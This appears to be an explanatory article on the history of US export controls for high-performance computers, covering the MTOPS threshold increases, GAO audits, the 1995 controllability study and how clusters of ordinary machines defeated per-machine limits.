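The waiting period was so long that the administration considered each new notification level out of date by the time it could take effect. In July 1999 Clinton proposed raising the level to 6,500 MTOPS, and the change took effect on February 1, 2000. That same day, he announced an increase to 12,500. That level took effect on August 14, and 16 days later he announced another increase, to 28,000. In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

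### Five rises in 30 months

The administration had been expected to raise the limits early in 1999 but held back to avoid partisan attacks. It acted on July 1, little more than a month after the Cox report. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, months of lobbying by computer companies had by then won over leading Republicans. Senate Majority Leader Trent Lott was among those who wrote to Clinton demanding a revision. George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, and Christopher Cox, who had chaired the committee behind the report, also called for help for the industry.

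The companies argued that foreign competitors could exceed the American limits by putting several processors in one machine. A desktop with a single Pentium III was rated at about 1,300 MTOPS, but Intel expected to sell chips rated above 5,000 within a year. Two of those in one machine would exceed the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers in China. The industry also expected hundreds of thousands of small and medium-sized businesses to buy multiprocessor machines, so unless the government acted, it would soon be requiring licenses for ordinary office equipment.

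The Defense Department agreed to the rise on the condition that military and civilian buyers would still face separate limits and that no formula would raise the limits automatically. John Hamre, the deputy secretary, said that his department had irritated people but that the others had accommodated all its concerns. The separate limits lasted only until August 2000. Refusing an automatic formula had a longer effect, because officials had to make and defend a new decision each time the market changed.

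The Clinton administration raised the threshold again in February 2000 and in August. On January 10, 2001, ten days before leaving office, Clinton raised it to 85,000, effective February 26, and merged tiers 1 and 2, which ended licensing for South Korea and most of Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Wagner's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* reports that the outgoing administration would have preferred to drop most hardware controls and keep those on sensitive software. The new administration took much the same view. At his confirmation hearing that month, Colin Powell, the incoming Secretary of State, said of fast computers that "if we don't sell them, somebody else will."

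The last increase in the MTOPS threshold began in August 2001, when the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to the government asking for a change. Defense officials told GAO that industry representatives had said servers with 32 Itanium chips would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important market in the long term, and that foreign firms would capture it if the threshold stayed where it was. President Bush announced the new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS on January 2, 2002.

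Very little trade was directly at stake. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and rejected only one. Six of the approved applications were for China. In 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, China took about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components. License applications to sell computer equipment, software and technology to China that year totaled $35 million. The companies' stronger argument was that they would need licenses for more sales later if the threshold stayed the same while their standard products became faster.

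### Did the official reasons hold up?

Congress had asked GAO to check the President's reports against the three requirements in the 1997 act. GAO found fault with every report it reviewed.

The August 2000 report had to address all militarily significant uses of computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that it covered 22. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments by Goodman and two colleagues had listed 172, of which 47 fell between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. Defense officials had relied on that study because they lacked the resources to do their own, but they reported on only three of its ten categories.

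The count shows that officials had not done what the law required, but it is weaker evidence that the new threshold was dangerous. The 1998 study recorded the speed of the machines people had used to run each program, and a slower machine could often have run a version of it. GAO acknowledged this in a footnote.

The President's report was also vague about the effect on American security. It said that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries had little experience with such applications and were unlikely to put the machines to military use. But it said Russia and China had shown they could use them, and it did not consider what they might do with faster ones.

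The President's report named ten companies as makers of 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for its 2002 review and found that by May only Unisys was producing such a machine. Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. A research firm's data showed no shipments in the first quarter of the year. Unisys's director of government affairs co-chaired the coalition that had asked for the new threshold.

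Commerce could have checked the forecast through a formal assessment of foreign availability. Officials told the auditors they had not done one because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources. Instead, they had held meetings and looked at the manufacturers' websites. Defense officials acknowledged that the figure of 190,000 came from the market and their sense of what they could control, not from any analysis of military uses.

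The Commerce Department rejected the criticism, saying that the administration had conducted a thorough review and consulted other agencies and governments. It conceded that the market for the servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but argued that this mattered little because buyers could link cheaper machines together. It also denied that the industry's letter alone had prompted the change, arguing that most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to remove computers from the control list altogether. GAO replied that the officials who prepared the report had confirmed that the letter started the process.

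The State Department accepted that the analysis had gaps but said they did not affect the main conclusion, that governments could no longer control high-performance computers effectively. Weapons designers could do nearly all their work on uncontrolled machines, though a little more slowly, and the American nuclear laboratories were themselves moving to networks of ordinary workstations.

GAO and the State Department disagreed about what to conclude from the fact that computers rated at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. GAO saw this as a reason to study what such machines could do for China or Russia before lifting controls on them. The State Department thought GAO had overlooked what the figure implied for any remaining controls, since so few military tasks needed a machine above the limit.

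GAO had called the controls ineffective in 2000, and Commerce quoted that finding in its reply. GAO answered that linked machines were slower and harder to run than a single fast computer, and that the higher threshold would spare buyers that trouble. GAO and State therefore disagreed partly about whether a control is worth keeping when it can only make an adversary's work slower and more expensive. The President's report did not try to settle this question, although the law required an assessment of the security effects.

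GAO, not the industry, was right about the timing. But by 2004 most new desktop computers rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many had passed the 1996 civilian limit and the fastest were close to the July 1999 limit. A more careful forecast might have delayed the 2002 increase by a year or two, but it would not have made the old threshold last.

### The allies' limit

The 2002 decision also put the United States out of step with its Wassenaar partners, whose common level was still 28,000 MTOPS. The United States formally kept to that level but widened its license exception to cover machines up to 190,000 MTOPS. American companies could now sell computers without a license when some of their foreign competitors still needed one for comparable machines, and other members complained. State Department officials worried that this would make it harder to reach agreement on other goods.

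The Wassenaar members adopted 190,000 MTOPS as their common level in December 2002, and the United States added it to its own control list a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). After that, computers up to that level could be exported without a license except to embargoed and sanctioned countries.

In its 2002 reply, the State Department wrongly predicted that other Wassenaar members would never accept a limit based on adjusted billions of floating-point operations per second, because such a measure would favor some manufacturers over others. Three years later, they unanimously adopted a similar measure, weighted teraflops.

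### What happened after 2006

GAO reviewed the 2006 move to 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT) and again found that the President's report had not fully met any of the three requirements. The Defense Department replied that computers changed too fast for it to be practical to list every military application, and that many exported machines were already becoming obsolete because a computer lasted only three to six years. GAO answered that a computer too old for the American government could still be useful to another country's military. GAO also noted that the President's report did not mention asking Congress to relax the requirement.

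Officials kept raising the limit. Later versions of the rules set it at 3 WT, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records another increase in 2016. By 2022 it was 29 WT. On March 14, 2023, officials raised it to 70 WT, or a peak of about 233 teraflops for a computer with ordinary processors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains the higher limit with reasoning similar to that used in 2002. Servers with sockets for 32 processors were approaching the old limit and would probably pass it with the latest chips. Banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted these machines for their databases. The Wassenaar members chose a level they thought would leave room for a few years' growth, and the Bureau expected no change in the number of license applications.

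The limit rose from 0.75 to 70 WT in just under 17 years, a factor of 93, or a doubling about every 31 months. That is less than half as fast as it rose under MTOPS, though the comparison across two measures is rough. The later increases still tracked improvements in commercial servers.

Several attempts to repeal the 1997 act failed. Clinton recommended repeal in January 2001, but the House voted it down by 217 to 207 in May 2003. In 2018 Congress repealed the section of the older export law to which the 1997 provisions were attached as a note, but the provisions survived. Counsel Stack's text still gives the notification level as 2,000 MTOPS, or whatever level the President has set since. In June 2017 President Trump delegated the reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who sent one to Congress on January 13, 2023. The new limit of 70 WT took effect 60 days later.

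As of July 2026, exporters must also still file a report after shipping any computer above the limit to a tier 3 country, under the rule in eCFR's *High performance computers*, part of the government's online code of regulations. They must now include a license number, whereas the 1998 version required the number of the ten-day notice. The notice procedure no longer covers any of these sales because they all need a license.

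The tiers still exist too, although only tiers 1 and 3 remain in the current license exception. Under that exception, Bureau of Industry and Security rules allow exports of computers of any speed to tier 1 destinations, subject to restrictions on resale and weapons-related uses. The exception doesn't cover exports of computers above the limit to tier 3, which still includes China, Russia, India and Israel.

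### What the government gave up

The United States dropped some parts of the system outright. In 2000 it stopped setting a lower speed limit for military buyers, and in 2001 it ended licensing by speed for tier 2 countries. In January 2003 it lifted controls on most trade in general-purpose microprocessors. After that, chips rated above 6,500 MTOPS needed a license only for countries it listed as supporters of terrorism, and for military users or uses in countries such as China and Russia. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006, although the 1997 act still refers to it.

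The US government has never dropped the license requirement for the fastest complete computers. A company still needs permission to sell even one machine above 70 WT to China, and must report the shipment afterward. But officials have kept raising the limit so that ordinary commercial servers stay below it. Under a separate rule, a company still needs a license to sell a slower computer if it knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles.

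For China, the old computer limit is no longer the main restriction. In October 2022 the US government introduced separate controls on advanced chips and supercomputers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes them as a response to China's military modernization and surveillance.

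## How did analysts decide that a computer could no longer be controlled?

Whenever US officials raised the threshold, they argued that they could no longer control the machines below the new level. For the January 1996 increase, they relied mainly on a study that Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart published in November 1995. A working group chaired by the National Security Council had asked for a review early in 1995, before new talks with Japan, and Goodman and his colleagues had about three months to contribute to it.

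Two of the analysts had worked on the question before. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) discussed it for a joint meeting of the American and Russian academies of sciences. Its co-authors included Wolcott and the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Three premises

In the 1995 study, Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if three things are true:

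1. Some tasks of great importance to national security need a high-performance computer. Without one, they are impossible or give much worse results.
2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those tasks.
3. The machines have features that allow governments to control who gets them.

Export controls on fast computers rest on three premises: some important tasks need a fast computer, a rival could use the results, and governments can keep track of the machines. If either of the first two is false, the controls have no purpose, and if the third is false, they will not work. Goodman and colleagues thought all three had held during the Cold War and wanted to find out whether they still did. They pointed out that the rules also assumed a single number, such as CTP, could measure how useful a machine was.

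### The rising floor

To show how the premises played out over time, the analysts drew a chart with years along the bottom and computing speed up the side. Each military task hangs from the top like a stalactite. Its tip marks the task's minimum requirement, the least computing power needed to do it usefully. The tip stays level, or sinks slowly as better software gets the same result with fewer operations. Engineers keep asking for faster machines to solve larger problems in finer detail, but the older machines can still solve the original problems.

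The line rising from the bottom of the chart shows the speed of the most powerful uncontrollable system, meaning a computer sold so widely, and so easy to move or upgrade, that export rules cannot in practice keep it from a determined buyer. Once the line passes the tip of a task's stalactite, a rival can get a good enough machine for that task regardless of the rules. A higher line shows the fastest machine on sale, and a workable threshold has to lie between the two lines.

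Analysts setting the lower limit, or floor, also had to consider computers that rivals could build themselves. In 1992 India introduced the Param 8600, which reached a peak of 1,500 Mflops with 64 processors, and China's Galaxy-II passed its state tests at 400 Mflops. But American workstation companies had begun putting many ordinary processors into one machine with shared memory, and the speed of these multiprocessors had grown about a hundredfold in three years. By 1995 they had overtaken most or all of the foreign projects, so Western products set the floor. Western products still set it in 1998, when GAO reported that American officials put China's own machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but the officials could not confirm it.

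A government could enforce a threshold anywhere between the floor and the fastest machine, and the choice depended on its goals. It could set the threshold at the floor to control as much as possible. It could set the threshold just below the least demanding military task above the floor, which would allow some sales without giving up control of computers needed for any of those tasks. Or it could accept some military harm for the sake of trade and choose a level with many potential sales below it but few military tasks.

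### What made a machine hard to control

Whether a computer could be controlled depended partly on how much money and effort governments and companies would put into tracking it, and Goodman and colleagues did not claim a sharp line between controllable and uncontrollable computers. But some features clearly made control harder.

One factor analysts considered was a computer's size. A traditional supercomputer might need liquid cooling, a special power supply and its own room, so its owner could not easily move it unnoticed. Smaller machines could run in an ordinary office. Age also mattered, because owners replaced computers quickly. One manufacturer said its customers removed half of its systems within four years and nearly all within ten. Once an owner resold a machine, the manufacturer might not know where it was or how it was being used.

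Upgrades were a more serious problem because a buyer could order a small machine that needed no special license and add processors later. Most multiprocessors had to be switched off while the owner inserted new boards, but Cray's CS6400 could be upgraded while running. In March 1994, Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for its PowerChallenge with two processors and $1.2 million with the maximum of 18. Turning the small version into the large one took money but no engineering skill. Manufacturers had relied on their service staff to notice how customers used their machines, but owners could install the boards without them.

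Control also depended on how many machines companies sold and how they sold them. A manufacturer can keep track of a dozen computers but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of the number at which tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Makers of the largest systems usually sold them directly, but workstation companies used dealers, resellers and firms that built the computers into their own products, so no single company followed a machine from the factory to its user. A low entry price increased the number of buyers, especially below about half a million dollars, which many university and company departments could spend without higher approval.

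On this basis, Goodman and colleagues chose the Cray CS6400 and the Silicon Graphics Challenge series as the most powerful uncontrollable systems of mid-1995. Customers had installed several thousand Challenge cabinets. Both manufacturers were confident they knew where nearly all their cabinets were, but could not know how many processors owners had added since.

### The two-year lag

A new model can still be controlled when it first goes on sale, because there are few of them and nobody is selling one second-hand. Goodman and colleagues assumed that it became uncontrollable after about two years, roughly when the manufacturer replaced it. This assumption also helped them forecast, because the machines that would set the floor in 1997 were already coming onto the market in 1995.

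The analysts put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Their chart showed roughly 4,200 for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997.

The two-year lag was a matter of judgment. Workstation companies often made 70 to 90 percent of a model's sales within two years, so Goodman and colleagues accepted that some models might be beyond control after one. A shorter lag would have raised the floor up to a year earlier each time. Because the market changed so fast, they wanted the government to repeat the whole analysis at least once a year. After raising the limits in January 1996, the government did not raise them again until July 1999.

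### The F-22 and other military tasks

To find the minimum requirements, Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications, mostly through the department's databases. These recorded which computers people used or wanted, but not the least powerful ones that would have been enough. For a small fraction of the applications, the researchers therefore asked scientists and engineers in interviews to name the least powerful computer that could do the work, then looked up its MTOPS rating. Many of the people interviewed found the question strange because they were used to arguing for faster computers, and their answers were partly subjective.

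The F-22 fighter is one of the clearest cases. Its designers wanted an aircraft that could evade radar and win air battles, so they had to solve the equations for radar reflection and airflow together. They used a Cray Y-MP rated at 958 MTOPS. By 1995 the floor for effective control was more than four times as high, and a rival could get that much computing power from an American multiprocessor sold through dealers. Even the government's supercomputer threshold, then 1,500 MTOPS, was above the Cray's rating.

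The F-22's minimum requirement may have been lower still. Goodman and colleagues wrote that an IBM mainframe of 189 MTOPS could probably have done the work, though the Cray was more economical because long runs leave expensive engineers and facilities idle. They also wrote that less capable equipment could not process the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but neither puts the F-22's requirement above the floor. A country with the right computer would still have needed the factories to build such an aircraft. Goodman and colleagues considered advanced composite materials a greater obstacle than computing for stealth aircraft in general.

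The table gives some of their other examples. The last column compares each minimum with their forecast of the floor.

| Task | Machine in use (MTOPS) | Least thought sufficient (MTOPS) | Floor passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft design | 189 | 0.8 | By 1995 |
| F-22 fighter design | 958 | Perhaps 189 | By 1995 |
| Design of more advanced nuclear weapons, with test data | Not given | 1,500 | By 1995 |
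| Design of a new strike aircraft for several services | 4,864 | 3,485 | By 1995 |
| Infrared detection of anti-ship missiles | 8,980 (development) | 7,400 | 1997 |
| Modeling sound in shallow water | Up to 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 | By 2000 |
| Military weather forecasts in 45 km detail | 10,625 | About 10,000 | By 2000 |
| Reducing submarine noise from turbulent water | 21,125 | 21,125 | Beyond the forecast |
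| Templates for automatic target recognition | 24,000 or more | Over 20,000 | Beyond the forecast |

More than two-thirds of the weapons-development tasks with usable data needed less computing power than the floor. Above the floor, Goodman and colleagues found one group of tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another at about 10,000.

Two of the traditional reasons for the controls, nuclear weapons and codebreaking, mostly no longer applied. A workstation of about 1,400 MTOPS could run "fairly robust" simulations of nuclear weapons, although the most powerful computers still mattered for maintaining confidence in old weapons without testing them. In codebreaking, a country could divide the possible keys among many cheap processors, each testing its share without waiting for the others. Goodman and colleagues concluded that codebreaking could no longer justify any threshold.

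Much of the remaining case for controls came from computers that armed forces used in the field. Nearly all the military operations the analysts examined needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and most needed more than 10,000. A system that detects incoming missiles has to respond at once and fit on a ship. On an aircraft, weight and electrical power are limited as well. An adversary could not replace such a computer with a roomful of workstations, even if their combined rating was higher. But some military systems could be improved without more computing power. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces greatly improved an inadequate communications network by changing only its software.

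The minimums also depended on which results counted as useful. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a global weather model at 120 km resolution, but tactical forecasts at 45 km resolution needed more than 10,000 MTOPS. The controls could already no longer stop an adversary who could accept the coarser forecast. Goodman and colleagues based their figures on American practice and acknowledged that scientists with poorer machines might find methods that required less computing.

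The analysts found very few tasks between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so a threshold of 7,000 would give up little and remain usable through 1996. The immediate gain for industry would also be small, because companies had sold only a few dozen machines at that level worldwide. Above 7,000, the analysts thought the likely harm to security outweighed the likely gain in sales. The government adopted 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3 but set the military limit at 2,000, well below the floor.

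### How the premises could fail

Goodman and colleagues concluded that the premises still held in 1995, though less strongly than during the Cold War, and described how each might fail. Fast computers would stop mattering if the floor overtook every important task and no demanding new ones appeared. They thought limited budgets could bring this about as easily as advances in technology. A laboratory short of money might buy several cheap machines instead of one very fast one, and take on only problems those machines could solve. A rival could then do the same work by buying the same machines.

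The premise about rivals would no longer hold if the countries with the necessary skills stopped being a threat. Goodman and colleagues left that question to foreign policy officials and the intelligence agencies.

The premise about control would fail if the floor rose to the level of the fastest machines on sale. Goodman and colleagues thought this could happen if manufacturers moved from specialized supercomputers to ordinary building blocks that customers could combine. In mid-1995 the gap was still wide, since the fastest available systems exceeded 100,000 MTOPS. About half of the world's 500 most powerful installations were above the floor, and Goodman and colleagues counted all of them as controllable "by definition". This is a weak point in their argument, because they had shown why governments would struggle to control machines below the floor but had said less about how well governments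 could control those above it.

Analysts expected the controls to lose value gradually before any premise behind them failed completely. They proposed keeping a list of the tasks that justified the controls. Officials would remove a task once someone could do it on uncontrollable computers at a similar cost, counting time and labor as well as hardware. A task would stay on the list if it could be done on those computers only with great effort and uncertainty. The analysts suggested that those who most wanted looser controls should bear some of the cost of proving that a task no longer belonged on the list.

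### The 1998 follow-up

Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise three years later with Patrick Homer. Their study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), provided much of the basis for the 1999 changes to the controls. They still thought hardware controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but had increasing difficulty finding any that strongly satisfied all three premises: the use had to be extremely important, a country of concern had to be likely to pursue it effectively, and the lack of a controllable computer had to set that country back severely.

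One group of submarine simulations in the 1995 study shows why so few tasks qualified. A single run took 10 to 20 hours on a Cray rated at 21,125 MTOPS, and the designers needed at least 2,000 runs, or between two and five years of continuous computing. A machine at the 1995 floor would have taken about five times as long, even if it had run the program equally well, so the task was out of reach for a country without a controlled computer. But Goodman and colleagues noted that such a country would also need advanced materials and precision machine tools to build the submarine. Without those, denying it the computer would matter much less.

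The 1998 study also proposed that officials judge each computer by the highest speed it could reach with added processors, rather than by its speed when exported. According to GAO, this would remove the worry that buyers were secretly upgrading machines, and so bring such machines back under control. If GAO was right, the 1995 floor depended on how the government wrote its licensing rules as well as on the technology. The change would not have helped officials find machines that dealers had already sold.

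When the government released the study, the Bureau of Export Administration announced that the 1995 forecast had proved correct. According to the bureau, the forecast was that computers of more than 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. This was an easy test, because Goodman and colleagues had put the floor for 1997 at about 7,500 MTOPS.

GAO's export figures give some idea of how the harder forecast turned out. From January 1996 to September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 computers of at least 2,000 MTOPS, of which only 329 were above 7,000. That number is above the lowest estimate of how many machines a company could track, but far below the highest. The figures leave out sales within the United States and upgrades after delivery, so they don't show whether machines of 7,500 MTOPS had become uncontrollable by the forecast date.

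### Was there enough evidence?

In September 1998, GAO published a critical review of the 1995 study and the decision based on it. GAO found no empirical evidence that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues had assumed that computers would leak to countries of concern and that preventing this would cost too much, but had not estimated the cost. Their thresholds for the separate factors were vague, and one ranged from 200 machines to several thousand. GAO also asked government agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an exported American computer, and they provided no evidence of this.

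GAO's other main objection was that the study covered only American uses of fast computers, although the government had asked for an assessment of what other countries could do with them. Goodman told GAO that the government did not collect enough data for this. The study did include a table roughly indicating some countries' abilities, but it recommended gathering better data. The government went ahead without a threat assessment of its own. In a companion report, GAO found that nuclear weapons were the only area where officials had since identified how particular countries might use such computers, and at what speeds. Critics in Congress repeated both objections in 1999.

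The Energy Department's nuclear assessment, completed in June 1998, concluded that fast computers could help China's weapons program most, especially under a ban on testing. It added that India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, might now make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. This supported GAO's view that the government should have studied the threat first. But that whole range was below the 1995 floor, so if Goodman and colleagues were right about the floor, the United States could not have prevented the harm even if a better assessment had identified it.

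GAO also looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales, and Japan, Germany and Britain had their own export controls, so GAO doubted that China or Russia could readily buy a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS from a foreign company without restrictions. This did not refute the 1995 study, because the most powerful uncontrollable machines in that study were American. The danger was that buyers would get them through dealers or second-hand, or upgrade smaller ones.

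The Commerce Department made a similar point in its reply. According to GAO's summary, the department called foreign availability a Cold War concept that made little sense in global markets, and argued that tens of thousands or even millions of systems were already in use. It supplied no documents to support those figures. GAO answered that foreign availability was still in the export law. It also quoted the department's own annual report from that March, in which Commerce had called setting controls above foreign availability "the key to effective export controls".

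Commerce also argued that computing power was a secondary factor in many military programs. When GAO asked for the research behind this claim, the department could cite only the 1995 study. But the Defense Department had listed high-performance computing among its militarily critical technologies. Defense officials replied that they had considered the security risks in 1995 and that the study was only one of many sources. GAO examined the four sources they named and found that the two conclusions the government had announced to justify its decision came only from the study.

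The study also contains two dating errors that suggest haste. Goodman and colleagues wrote that engineers designed the F-117A between 1978 and 1980 on an IBM 3090, a mainframe that IBM did not introduce until 1985. They also wrote that a Sun workstation was used in the 1991 Gulf War, but elsewhere dated the same machine to June 1992. Neither error changes the floor, which they worked out from commercial machines of the 1990s, but both weaken confidence in the figures for individual military tasks.

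GAO said a proper assessment of controllability would require actual data, an estimate of enforcement costs, and a comparison with other ways of extending the controls. It found that the government had done none of this before the 1995 decision. GAO objected to the lack of proof, but it did not show that officials could have tracked the machines at a reasonable cost.

GAO recommended that the government consider two ways to deal with upgrades. Officials could review computers based on the highest speed they could reach, as the 1998 study had proposed, or require companies to modify machines for tier 3 countries so that buyers could not upgrade them beyond the permitted level. GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented, although it noted that the departments had examined neither option and planned no further action.

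## Why did linking ordinary machines defeat a limit on single machines?

The limits described so far applied to one computer at a time. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues based their floor mainly on systems with many processors inside one machine, and wrote that they had "only minimally considered" most other ways of combining computers. They warned that networked computers would be hard to control and hard to rate with a single number, and recommended a separate study. By May 1999 people had used freely available parts to build clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the level at which a civilian buyer in China then needed a license.

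### How a cluster works

A cluster consists of separate computers, each with its own processor and memory, joined by a network. A programmer divides a problem into parts and gives one to each computer. The computers work on their parts at the same time, then send results to one another or to a central machine that combines them. American military researchers experimented with combining computers in the 1960s, and McLoughlin and Fergusson write that commercial users adopted the practice more widely in the 1990s.

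A cluster helps most when its computers rarely have to exchange results. In codebreaking they hardly ever do, so a thousand computers finish almost a thousand times as fast as one.

A weather model is much harder to divide among computers. It splits the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates how the air in each box changes over the next minute or so, based on the air in the surrounding boxes. If each computer handles one block of the grid, it needs new values from the edges of neighboring blocks before it can start the next step, so the whole cluster has to wait for the slowest exchange.

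Suppose one computer needs 10 seconds of arithmetic for each step, and exchanging the edge values over an ordinary network takes 0.1 seconds, however many computers take part. With n computers, each step takes

T = 10/n + 0.1 seconds

| Computers | Seconds per step | Gain over one computer | Gain if the network is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 9 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 0.20 | 50 times | 91 times |
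| 1,000 | 0.11 | 91 times | 500 times |

The first hundred computers make the forecast 50 times faster, but adding another 900 less than doubles that gain, because by then the computers spend about nine-tenths of each step waiting for the network. Adding computers could never make this forecast more than 100 times faster. A better network helps far more than extra machines.

Clusters work better on large problems. If a block of the grid is twice as long on each side, it contains eight times as many boxes but has only four times as much surface, so each computer does more arithmetic for each value it exchanges with the others. This helps a scientist who wants a more detailed simulation and can wait for it more than it helps a forecaster who needs the same forecast sooner.

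### Clusters overtake the threshold

In its December 2000 report, GAO called the controls ineffective mainly because of clusters. The Commerce Department's own technical advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that clusters could reach 70,000 MTOPS, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. When President Clinton raised the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS that August, the new limit was still well below what a buyer could assemble without a license.

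A cluster of this size did not need many machines. A Pentium III desktop rated about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, so 54 of them add up to about 70,000. GAO warned that such sums overstate a cluster's real speed because they leave out the time spent handing out tasks and exchanging results. But each of the 54 computers was far below the threshold, so any one sale would have looked to an official like an ordinary purchase of office equipment.

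Livermore's analysts found that linking computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. The software that made them work together was widely available, some of it free on the internet, and universities around the world taught the programming methods. The analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security", and that it was inconsistent to control single machines when clusters could exceed the limits.

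GAO's report included photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian facility was advertising a system made from clusters of workstations and commercially available network equipment. The Commerce Department had listed that facility as a buyer that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction or missiles. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the Cox Committee found users in China linking less powerful American machines to get more computing power.

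The White House knew about clusters. Clinton's two reports to Congress in 2000 described them as cheap and widely available, but did not mention that clusters had already passed the new thresholds. GAO said that including this fact would have shown that the control system was ineffective.

### Harder to run than to build

Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in many countries, including China and India, knew how to build clusters. Running one was harder, because a busy computing center has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data between the computers, their disks and long-term storage. Manufacturers of complete systems supplied software for this, but the owner of a home-made cluster had to do much of it by hand. Livermore's analysts thought this would be less of an obstacle in India and China, where skilled labor was plentiful and cheap.

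Clusters were also less efficient. According to Livermore, they performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers manufacturers sold as complete systems. If that ratio holds for machines with the same rating, a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS did about as much useful work as a manufactured system of 23,000 MTOPS, slightly below the August 2000 threshold. The owner could make up the difference by adding computers, but only for tasks that more computers would speed up.

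### The departments disagree

Defense Department officials disagreed about how much these drawbacks mattered. The department's February 2001 report, which recommended controlling software instead, found that "by late 1999, MTOPS controls could be easily circumvented", according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). But a department study that October found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the stand-alone systems American companies sold, and that other countries' use of clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer.

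The department was still divided in 2002, when GAO reviewed the increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. The offices responsible for science and for technology security policy said that countries such as China could build clusters that exceeded even that level, so controls on all high-performance computers were ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought such countries still faced serious obstacles and that the controls worked.

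The State Department sided with the first group. It accepted that a buyer might need proprietary software and technology to make a cluster directly comparable to a large mainframe, but argued that this would not stop anyone who wanted a cluster for a particular task. It said clusters could do the same job as controlled machines "in the vast majority of applications", and that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing the software.

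The October 2001 study and the State Department's position are closer than they look, because a cluster can be worse than a supercomputer and still be good enough for some tasks.

State's argument works best for problems that divide easily or have no urgent deadline. Codebreaking is the clearest example, but much weapons design also fits, because engineers run the same program many times with small changes. The 2,000 submarine simulations in the 1995 study would have kept a Cray busy for years. By August 2000 a single mass-market chip could reach about 3,500 MTOPS, a sixth of that Cray's rating. If speed were proportional to the rating, a hundred desktop computers with that chip, each doing a separate run, could finish all 2,000 in 7 to 14 weeks. Even if they were only a third as efficient as the Cray, they would need less than a year. These estimates assume that each run fits into one computer's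 memory and that the engineers can plan most of the runs in advance.

Nuclear weapons work also supports the State Department's view. In April 2001 the Energy Department told Congress that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS would exceed that level even if it delivered only a third of its rating.

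The skeptics in the Defense Department had a better case for tasks that need constant communication between machines or a very fast answer. Members of Commerce's advisory committee and a Defense official told GAO that clusters might be impractical for problems that programmers could not break up, and for battlefield operations that depend on rapid solutions. Detailed military weather forecasts were also hard to run on clusters with the networks of the time. But the President's August 2000 report acknowledged only a small number of applications that still needed traditional machines, and it did not name them, so nobody could say how much a control on those machines would protect.

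### What later supercomputers showed

The American government already relied on large numbers of linked processors for its own most demanding work. The House Select Committee under Christopher Cox said the fastest computer then available was ASCI Blue Pacific, a 5,856-processor machine that IBM had helped develop for Livermore.

For a few years, the evidence was mixed. Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine built for climate research, was the fastest computer in the world from 2002 until 2004. *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), the National Research Council's review of American supercomputing, concluded that clusters of ordinary parts satisfied many users. But some important applications needed the faster memory of custom-built machines, and many needed better connections between processors. The council considered some of these applications vital to national security, and it expected communication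 delays to become a bigger problem as processors got faster.

Even so, nearly all of today's large supercomputers are clusters, which consist of many separate computers joined by a network, and weather services use them for their forecasts. Almost 92 percent of the 500 systems on the June 2026 Top500 list had Intel or AMD main processors, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). More than half of the 500 also used accelerators, mostly graphics chips, to speed up the arithmetic.

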